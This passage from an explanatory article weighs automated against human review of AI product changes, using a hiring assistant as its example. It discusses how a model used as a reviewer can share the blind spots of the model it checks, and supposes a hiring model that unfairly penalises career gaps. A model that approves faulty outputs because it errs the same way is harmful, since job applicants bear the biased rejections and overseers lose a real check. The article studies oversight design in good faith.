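| Review also becomes five times faster | 4 days | 2 days | 6 days | 8.3 times faster |

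If review still took ten days, releases could become at most five times faster, even if the other work took no time. Faster releases would also require more reviewers. A panel that handles one release at a time could serve five product teams when each team releases every 50 days, but only one when each releases every 14 days.

A company should find out how the ten days are spent before it automates the work. If a case waits seven days for a reviewer who then works on it for three, hiring enough reviewers to end the wait would cut the release time to seven days, making releases 7.1 times faster without automating any judgement. Some evidence also takes time to collect, whoever reviews it. If the reviewers want a three-week trial with real employers, faster software won't shorten it.

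### Are low-risk cases safe to automate?

Companies usually compromise by automating reviews of low-risk cases, where a mistake does little harm, and leaving the others to people. But they have to sort the cases by risk first, and a sorting mistake can send a dangerous change to the automated reviewer, which is less reliable.

The sentence "Prefer applicants who can start soon" would look harmless on a questionnaire, but it changed the result for 12% of the test applicants. The company should therefore use a light test as well as the team's answers to sort updates, and product teams shouldn't decide alone whether their projects need human review.

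Even a correctly sorted case needs a reviewer that doesn't share the product's blind spots. If the language model in the hiring assistant treats a career gap as a sign of poor work, the same model will probably approve the resulting rejections when it reviews them. Switching to another company's model may not be enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

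A second check can lose most of its benefit if it misses many of the same faults as the first. Suppose the product's own safeguards miss 20% of faults, and so does the reviewing model. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of faults get past both, but if they miss the same faults, 20% do. Counting rejections by sex and age is also useful, because it doesn't rely on a language model.

People also need to check large samples of what the system approves. Suppose a company makes 10,000 product changes a year. Its staff review the riskiest 1,000, and an automated system reviews the other 9,000, of which 90 have a fault. The system catches half of these and approves the other 45, so about 0.5% of its approvals are wrong. If staff check 300 approvals at random, they have a 22% chance of finding no faults. If they recognize only half the faults they see, the chance rises to 47%. Finding no faults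 in a sample of 300 would therefore be weak evidence that the system works.

The best argument for automation is that without it, there is often no review. Without the system, the company in this example would have released all 90 faults, because its staff had no time to review those 9,000 changes. An automated check can rerun the same tests at night, after a one-word edit, or for the hundredth time that week, when a person would have stopped paying attention.

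People also miss risks, or see them and approve the product anyway. According to Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved a document that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. A former employee who criticized the automation told NPR that outside scrutiny of Meta's new products regularly found problems the company should have taken more seriously. Many of those products had presumably gone through human review.

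This supports adding automated review more strongly than it supports replacing staff. Suppose the riskiest 1,000 changes contain 110 faults. Staff would catch 80% of them, or 88, and the automated system would catch half, or 55. Replacing the staff would let through 33 more faults, all in products where a fault is likely to do the most harm. The company could still truthfully report an improvement, because the automated system would catch 100 faults across all changes, compared with 88 for staff alone.
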